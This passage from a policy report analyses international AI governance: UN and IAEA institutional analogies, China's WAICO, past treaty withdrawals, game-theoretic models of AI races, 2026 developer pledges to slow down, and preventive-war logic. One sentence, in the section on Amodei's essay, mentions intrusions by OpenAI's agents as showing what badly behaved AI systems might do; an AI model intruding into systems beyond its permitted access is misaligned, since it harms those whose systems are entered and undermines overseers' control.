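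The League of Nations offers some evidence that Connally was right. In February 1933 its Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against and gave notice a month later that it was leaving. No permanent member has left the United Nations. The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council for several months in 1950, and the Council authorized the defense of South Korea while it was absent. The Soviet Union then returned, and neither it nor Russia has given up the chance to vote since.

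Because of the veto, the Security Council can do almost nothing about the conduct of its own permanent members. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after it attacked. A similar rule for AI would probably make an institution acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but it would prevent the institution from acting against the two countries whose AI is most likely to require action. It would also renew an old grievance that great powers decide matters for everyone else. According to *After Shenzhen, the Wider UN Membership Must Shape Reform* (Ryan, 2026), commentators drew comparisons to Yalta when the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration on peace.

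The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material, gives its leading members milder protection. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 of them, ten with the states most advanced in nuclear technology and the rest with the most advanced states in regions that those ten leave out. All the members elect the other 22. The advanced states can therefore expect to be present for every Board decision, but none has a veto. India has long held one of the reserved seats even though it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

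The IAEA Board can take decisions that a major power dislikes. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with China and Russia in favor. Any of the Council's five permanent members could then veto penalties against Iran. This may be partly why the five accept majority rule on the Board.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency to share AI's benefits and monitor whether countries regulate frontier models properly. Its members could reserve seats for the states with the most AI compute and review the list as capacity shifts. Reserving other seats for states that control the chip supply would raise the problem of Taiwan, which Beijing would not accept as a member. The IAEA has dealt with this problem by continuing its inspections in Taiwan, under arrangements that involve the United States, after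 Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the early 1970s.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has chosen a design that is open to every state and that no state can block. In August 2025, a General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty experts, who serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Its main task is to summarize the evidence each year, in a form that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The experts present their findings at the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It asked the chairs to publish a summary of the discussion and did not ask governments to negotiate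 a treaty.

The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 it needed a vote to approve the forty names, which passed 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposition. Two of the panel's members nevertheless work at American universities. Because members do not represent governments, the panel can continue despite a government's opposition in a way that a committee of diplomats could not.

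The panel cannot make a company hand over information, and a developer in a country that rejects its authority has little reason to volunteer any. Chatham House adds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that its search for consensus tends to weaken texts until everyone can accept them. The panel avoids part of that problem because scientists write its assessments. Its influence will depend on whether governments use those assessments, as they have used scientific reports on climate change, though those reports took years to gain influence.

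China's officials and researchers often describe the UN as the proper center of AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by the China-based World Internet Conference with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, recommended a framework centered on the UN. It listed China's proposal for a separate organization among the efforts that would contribute to this framework, and the proposed organization was established eight months later.

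### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By August 12, China counted 38 founding members.

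The analyst Anna Sytnik describes the agreement's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in the governing council, which decides by a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus. If all 38 founders voted, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. On paper, this gives China far less protection than it has in the Security Council or on the IAEA Board.

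China can be generous because it has other sources of influence, and a government that prepares the proposals and pays for the projects may seldom need to win a vote. China hosts the secretariat and keeps the treaty documents. With the council's approval, the organization may take voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals. The agreement does not limit any one donor's share or require the organization to publish a list of donors. It also creates no permanent body of independent experts, although the organization intends to help coordinate technical standards, and it does not require arbitration when members disagree.

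For developing countries, the main attraction is practical help. China has promised 5,000 training places and a weather warning system for 30 countries. The UN has wider membership, as Sytnik points out, but it has no chips, cloud computing or model licenses to hand out.

No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined. Even BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China, is divided. Seven of its eleven members have joined, but not India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. India wants to speak for developing countries itself. According to Sytnik, it might join only if other members turned out to have real influence.

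Kazakhstan will test whether a country can work with both sides. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI, and a month later it became a founder of WAICO. WAICO's agreement allows membership in both, but Washington has drafted a warning that Pax Silica members may lose their place if they join a competing Chinese system. If Washington carries out that threat, countries that only wanted a source of training and equipment may end up choosing a bloc.

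It is unclear whether the organization legally exists yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government has accepted it. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on November 26, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so that date may apply only to Russia. Many other founders had not finished ratifying the agreement when Sytnik wrote.

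Since neither the United States nor its main allies belong to WAICO, it cannot restrain most frontier development, and nothing in its published aims suggests that China wants it to. It could still matter a great deal to countries that adopt Chinese standards along with Chinese equipment.

### Five departures

Major powers have left or suspended several security agreements since 2000. North Korea is not a major power, but it is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table summarizes five cases.

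| Case | Stated reason | Notice | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 | Need for defenses against "rogue states" and terrorists | Six months | Limits and inspections under a separate treaty, START I, until 2009 |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | American threats and biased inspectors | One day; the treaty requires three months | The treaty among its other members |
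| United States, Iran nuclear agreement, 2018 | Limits that would expire; no coverage of missiles | None required | Iranian compliance for about a year, and reduced inspections after that |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 2019 | A banned Russian missile | Six months | A Russian moratorium of doubtful value, until 2025 |
| Russia, New START (suspension), 2023 | American support for Ukraine | None; the treaty has no suspension clause | Approximate respect for the limits, and notices of missile launches |

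The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would feel safe if the other could block its retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice of American withdrawal in December 2001. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, and in May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty on warheads. The withdrawal seemed to do little harm for some years, but in March 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and presented them as Russia's answer to it. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but this case suggests that the effects of leaving a treaty can take more than a decade to appear.

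The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The Trump administration left the treaty because Russia had deployed a missile that it prohibited, a finding that NATO allies supported. The administration also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. The United States tested a previously banned missile 16 days after the treaty ended. The treaty's main problem was that one party had probably been cheating for years, which an exit clause could not solve.

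The Iran agreement of 2015 limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It consisted of political commitments, and President Barack Obama entered it without a Senate vote. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, reaching 60 percent enrichment in 2021.

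North Korea has used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause twice. It first gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, after IAEA inspectors had asked to visit two suspected waste sites. American diplomats used those months to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for about eight years, but collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, claiming that the other 89 days had passed in 1993. The treaty's members have never formally agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, using plutonium from a program it had developed largely while it was a member.

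When Putin suspended New START in February 2023, he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear bases while the United States was helping Ukraine attack them. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing its own data. Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limit on warheads. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded that limit during parts of 2024, but it could not be certain because the inspections and data exchanges had ended. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The two countries could not extend it again because it allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021.

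### What holds a state in

Withdrawal is not especially rare. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) reports about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945. A 2019 study of 493 international organizations by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 exits. States were more likely to leave when their political preferences differed from those of other members, and the study found little evidence that nationalist governments were the main cause. This suggests that good rules can keep a state in an agreement during a temporary dispute, but probably not after a lasting change in its interests.

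The best-supported way to keep countries in an agreement is to give them benefits that they lose if they leave. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, which threatened outsiders with trade restrictions. The threat may not be the reason, because substitutes for the banned chemicals soon became cheap and few members had much to gain by leaving. This method is also weaker against a country like North Korea, which had few commercial or diplomatic ties to lose and valued a bomb more than any of them.

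Belfield would apply the same idea to AI through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if the international agency had certified its regulation. This would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls because the chip supply chain has fewer manufacturers. Each sensitive nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country that left would keep its existing chips but fall behind as they aged. That could give most countries a strong incentive to stay, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would shrink as Huawei's chips improved. To keep the United States in, the agreement would need to offer some other benefit, such as reliable warning of accidents in China.

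Notice periods have prevented more withdrawals than their modest legal effect might suggest. Three months was long enough for North Korea to change its decision to withdraw in 1993. In July 2020, Trump gave the required one-year notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and Joe Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term in January 2025. He was still president a year later, and the United States left. A notice period helps if a government is bargaining or may soon lose power. It did not save the missile treaties, because Bush and Trump had already decided to leave them.

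For AI, a long notice period could also be dangerous. If the computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, it grows by almost 60 percent during a six-month notice period. A departing state could use that time to prepare to expand quickly as soon as its obligations ended. The other members would have the same six months to respond, but only if the departing state still had to report what it was doing.

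A review date gives governments a chance to correct an agreement without leaving it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. New START, by contrast, was set to end unless both sides acted. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty expired. Expiry dates also gave critics of the Iran agreement one of their best arguments. It seems wiser to hold regular reviews and let the agreement continue if the parties cannot agree on changes, although a state that expects the technology to change quickly may refuse to sign anything without an end date.

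Suspension can preserve part of an agreement. After Russia suspended New START, the warhead limits stayed roughly in place for three years, which might not have happened if Russia had withdrawn outright. But Russia never resumed inspections. It also never returned to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which it suspended in 2007 and formally left in 2023. Judging by these two cases, suspension delays the end of an agreement but does not prevent it. An AI agreement could at least define in advance which duties a state may suspend, for how long, and which duties continue regardless, such as warning of serious accidents.

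Domestic law may not stop a US president from leaving a treaty. In 2019 Congress required the administration to give it 120 days' warning before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, but no president has tested it. Domestic law is more useful for preserving what an agreement requires. American rules on ozone-destroying chemicals are part of the Clean Air Act, so they would remain even if a president left the Montreal Protocol. In China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, neither kind of law would restrain a leader who had decided to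 leave.

Technical contacts often outlast the leaders who approve them. From the early 1990s, American and Russian nuclear laboratories worked together to protect weapons and material from theft. This work continued under three American presidents and through the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but most of it stopped in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The Biden administration launched a network of government AI testing institutes in 2024, and it was still operating under Trump at the end of 2025, with a new name that leaves out the word "safety". China is not a member, so American and Chinese testers have no comparable working relationship that could survive a quarrel between their presidents.

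## How competition reduces caution

A developer or state that spends three more months testing an AI system gives its rivals three months to catch up. This is the main reason to expect arms-race instability in AI. The pressure to cut testing short depends on what each side would gain by racing while the other held back, how close the two are, and what they know about each other.

### Two games

In both games, two governments each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. A government that shows restraint alone gets 0. The games differ only in the payoff for racing alone.

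| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 5 | 2 |
| Race, second game | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both showed restraint. This is a two-player version of the prisoners' dilemma that underlies free riding on treaties.

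In the second game, the best choice depends on p, the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though neither side wants a race.

Assurance is enough to solve the second game. If each government could see that the other had stopped, neither would gain by starting again. In the first game, a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race, because it would get 5, so racing has to be penalized. A penalty of more than 2 on any government that races would make restraint better whatever the rival did. A penalty of 1.5 would make the first game like the second, because a government would then get 3.5 from racing alone and 0.5 if both raced. Each government would still need some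 assurance, but it would choose restraint once it thought its rival more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Rivals can also punish each other if they play the first game repeatedly. Suppose they play it every year, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races forever. Racing first raises a government's payoff by 1 this year and lowers it by 2 in every later year. Restraint is therefore better for a government that values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice the violation, that threshold rises to about 58 percent. But a government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to fear retaliation.

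Which game describes AI depends largely on how dangerous leaders think it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. When the states are almost level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, the situation becomes one of trust, like the second game, and if they fear it even more, both pause without needing any assurance. In another case, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers, and two of the preprint's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The order of the cases is more believable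 than any particular threshold.

A large prize for the winner can make extreme risks look reasonable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a game in which two companies compete for a prize of 100 and earn small amounts along the way. If both are careful, they tie, split the prize, and can expect 59 each. A company that alone cuts corners can expect 121.6 if no setback wipes out its winnings, so it gains by cutting corners until the chance of a setback reaches about 51 percent. If its rival also cuts corners, a careful company can expect only 5.4, and the chance of a setback has to exceed 92 percent before caution is the better choice. In the experiment, participants became less careful when they fell behind. The stakes were small, but the effect is worrying for any policy that relies on keeping a rival behind.

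### Two models of a technology race

These games mostly treat caution as a choice between two options. A real developer also decides how much caution to give up, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

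A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such enemies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could cut its own to just under 0.2 and win. It would then have almost a 20 percent chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

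The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when e is 1. A larger µ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are also weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. With µ at 2 and no information, adding three teams to the original two raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capability cuts the chance of disaster from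 42 to 23 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of their model's structure, but applies it to two states and adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

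When luck matters enough in the race, the result about information reverses, and states are safer if they know each other's capabilities. Cutting corners then adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals remain careful, and distant ones compete less. Under secrecy, a weak state keeps taking risks because it doesn't know how it compares with its rivals. In one example from the paper, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below that, where luck matters more. The two papers therefore agree about races in which the smallest lead wins, and disagree about other races only because Armstrong and colleagues left luck out. In both papers, states are safest when they don't know even their own capabilities, though no government could arrange that.

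Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, when the United States was close behind, and President Eisenhower sped up an American program he had given low priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. These examples fit the model, but the two cases also differed in many other ways, including how much each superpower cared about the rival in question.

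It is hard to say how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know what their efforts will produce. Much recent AI progress fits this description, since it has come from giving similar models more computing power. But competing companies have often matched each other's results within months, so a small lead may not decide much.

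Both models also leave out agreements. In them, a state that learns its rival's capability can respond only by changing its own precautions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race or "pace", which means that the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety research and waits, while a firm that is behind may catch up. In the kind of equilibrium the paper mainly studies, the firms race when the risk is low, may either race or pace when it is intermediate, and pace when it is high.

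Openness helps here because a firm that can hide its newest systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Learning that a rival is close behind may frighten a government that has no way to bargain, but reassure one that is checking whether the rival has kept a promise. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China. They count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so a government that also cared about its citizens would have more reason to hold back than the firms do.

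### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to the rule in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The company had loosened its policy before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third, but in May 2025 released a third-level model without fully doing so. Anthropic said a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

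This is good evidence that competition can weaken a firm's commitments, but much weaker evidence about governments. Anthropic can lose its customers and investors in a few bad quarters, while the United States would survive a year in second place. But a government that fears military defeat has more at stake than any company.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the summer's intrusions by OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved group of AI systems might do with greater abilities. He thought an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then adds limits agreed among developers in democratic countries, and finally coordination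 with authoritarian governments where possible.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a separate open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. These endorsements suggest that many developers see themselves in the second game, where each would slow down if it could trust the others to. But an endorsement is easy to give, and a company in the first game would also want its rivals to slow down.

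Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the essay. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its position. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei also thinks some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult for companies and would need government support. Congress could penalize an American company that raced ahead, but nobody has that power over both the American and Chinese governments.

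Companies have also slowed down on their own. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On November 30, Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between the two waits may be a rough measure of how much caution a company is willing to exercise alone. It is imprecise because Amodei said Anthropic's wait might become longer, and the company's shares rose about 10 percent on the day of the announcement.

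No incident forced Anthropic's six-week delay, so competition does not rule out every voluntary pause. But six weeks is short, and no government has similarly delayed a military AI program. A company can also announce a pause and let outside evaluators confirm it, which an army would be very reluctant to do.

Competition may sometimes increase caution. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.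 States have no obvious equivalent to this competition for staff.

Amodei wants the United States to seek agreements with Beijing while restricting China's access to chips and preventing the theft of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, describes a tension between slowing down and widening the lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the two can be compatible because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But chip controls may also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

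The first reactions from governments showed that the executives' agreement had not persuaded either government that the other would show restraint. Trump rejected a slowdown and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the episode, reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

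### Whether the United States and China are racing

Some writers question whether the United States and China are in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warns the United States against provoking it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the United States has no urgent need to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, if China has no plan to build it quickly.

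Chinese policy offers some support for this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and sets targets for adoption. Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, which would be an odd choice if they expected a decisive advantage from keeping them secret. However, open release may simply help companies that are behind win users.

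There is also evidence of more ambitious aims. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The Chinese government might not share these companies' goals, but it could adopt them quickly, and outsiders might not find out for some time. China's smaller share of the world's computing power is better evidence of its current capabilities than of its aims.

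A state can start a race because it mistakenly believes one is already under way. In 1957 the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Soviet leaders encouraged such fears by boasting. When better intelligence arrived in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how secrecy can lead a state that believes it is behind to take more risks. The case also shows that better information may not stop a race, because the United States built most of its more than 1,000 missiles after learning that it was ahead.

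The two games help explain why evidence about China's aims might not be enough to stop American leaders from racing. In the second game, leaders who became confident that China was holding back would have good reason to do the same. In the first, they would race anyway, because racing alone gives them the best outcome. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees the competition as the first game, or something close to it.

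American companies would keep competing with one another even if China stopped competing. Congress could reduce that part of the pressure, without any agreement with Beijing, by setting the same limits for all of them. The usual objection, that China would overtake the United States, is much weaker if China is mainly trying to use AI in its factories and public services.

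## How AI could give a state reason to attack first

A government that thinks a rival is pulling ahead in AI can try to catch up, or it can attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call such an attack preventive, because the attacker acts to avoid fighting or bargaining from weakness later. The choice is puzzling because war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing in advance to the division that a war would probably produce.

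### Why a declining state might attack

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders can still fail to reach it for two main reasons. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that this lack of trust, known as the commitment problem, can lead to war when power shifts quickly from one side to the other.

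A two-period bargaining model shows how. Two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and one of them is declining. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but in the next period with probability p − S. (p and S meant something else in the earlier calculation about first strikes.) The winner of a war takes everything in both periods, and war reduces each side's payoff by c per period.

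If p is 0.7 and c is 0.1, the declining state can expect 0.6 per period from a war now, and its rival can expect 0.2. The war wastes the remaining 0.2. Both states would therefore do better than war under any division that gave the declining state between 0.6 and 0.8 in both periods.

The rising state might promise 0.7, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. If S is 0.5, the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.2, and it can expect only 0.1 from fighting in the second period. The rising state then has to offer only 0.1 to avoid a war, and no court can make it offer more.

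It could compensate its rival in advance, but it cannot concede more than the whole 1 in the first period. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the declining state gives to the second period. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + d(p − c − S), while attacking now is worth (p − c) + d(p − c). Attacking is better if

d × S > 1 − (p − c).

With d at 0.9, the threshold for S is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44. A state with a 70 percent chance of winning today therefore attacks if it expects that chance to fall below about 26 percent. If it expects a drop of only 30 percentage points, the rising state can keep the peace, but only by conceding at least 0.87 in the first period.

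The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the states suffer the losses from war once instead of in each period, it falls to about 0.34. If the declining state bargains better in the second period and gets all the benefit of avoiding a war then, the threshold rises to about 0.64. The example also assumes that both governments know these numbers and that a war settles the matter for good. Powell lets the bargaining continue indefinitely, so a state that loses strength is worse off for longer. In his version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and the states are patient enough, a permanent shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to give the declining state reason to attack.

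Shifts this large are unusual. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell acknowledged that the theory's requirement of such a large shift may seem suspect, partly because a state that is losing ground can often spend more on weapons. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that the theory is also hard to test, because researchers would need to know what leaders expected.

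The formula identifies when an attack is tempting, but leaders often decide against one. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate.

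How well rivals can see a power shift coming may matter as much as its size. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes work with Alexandre Debs arguing that most large, rapid shifts result from military investments that states choose to make. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, the state would expect an attack and would not invest. On this account, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. An AI program fits fairly well, because it is a deliberate investment that outsiders can see only in part.

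### How AI might shift power

AI would make a preventive attack worthwhile only if a state's chance of winning fell sharply and quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen at two levels. AI might produce weapons that let one state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Or it might give one state a "strategic monopoly", in which rivals could no longer retaliate even with nuclear weapons.

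Fearon himself raises the best-developed doubts about this in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection whose essays reach sharply different conclusions. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it dangerous to invade. AI would have to remove that ability to retaliate before one nuclear power could safely conquer another.

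Rapid self-improvement is the broadest worry. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, a small lead could become a large one within months. In a September 2025 essay for the collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, a strategist at RAND, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it.

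AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, as Amodei warned a year later. That makes Mueller's date less certain, but it weakens his point about absorption much less. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who may disagree. A rival would therefore probably have some time to respond, though perhaps less against a cyberweapon, which would need far less manufacturing than a drone.

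The most direct threat to a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would be a way to find those weapons. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive because an enemy does not know where they are. AI might locate them by combining data from satellites, underwater sensors and intercepted signals. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide.

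Locating most of the weapons would not be enough. Suppose a country has 60 launchers and submarines, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has only about a 55 percent chance of destroying all 60. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since one software fault could ruin the whole attack and one breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher. The attacker could not find out which was more likely, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

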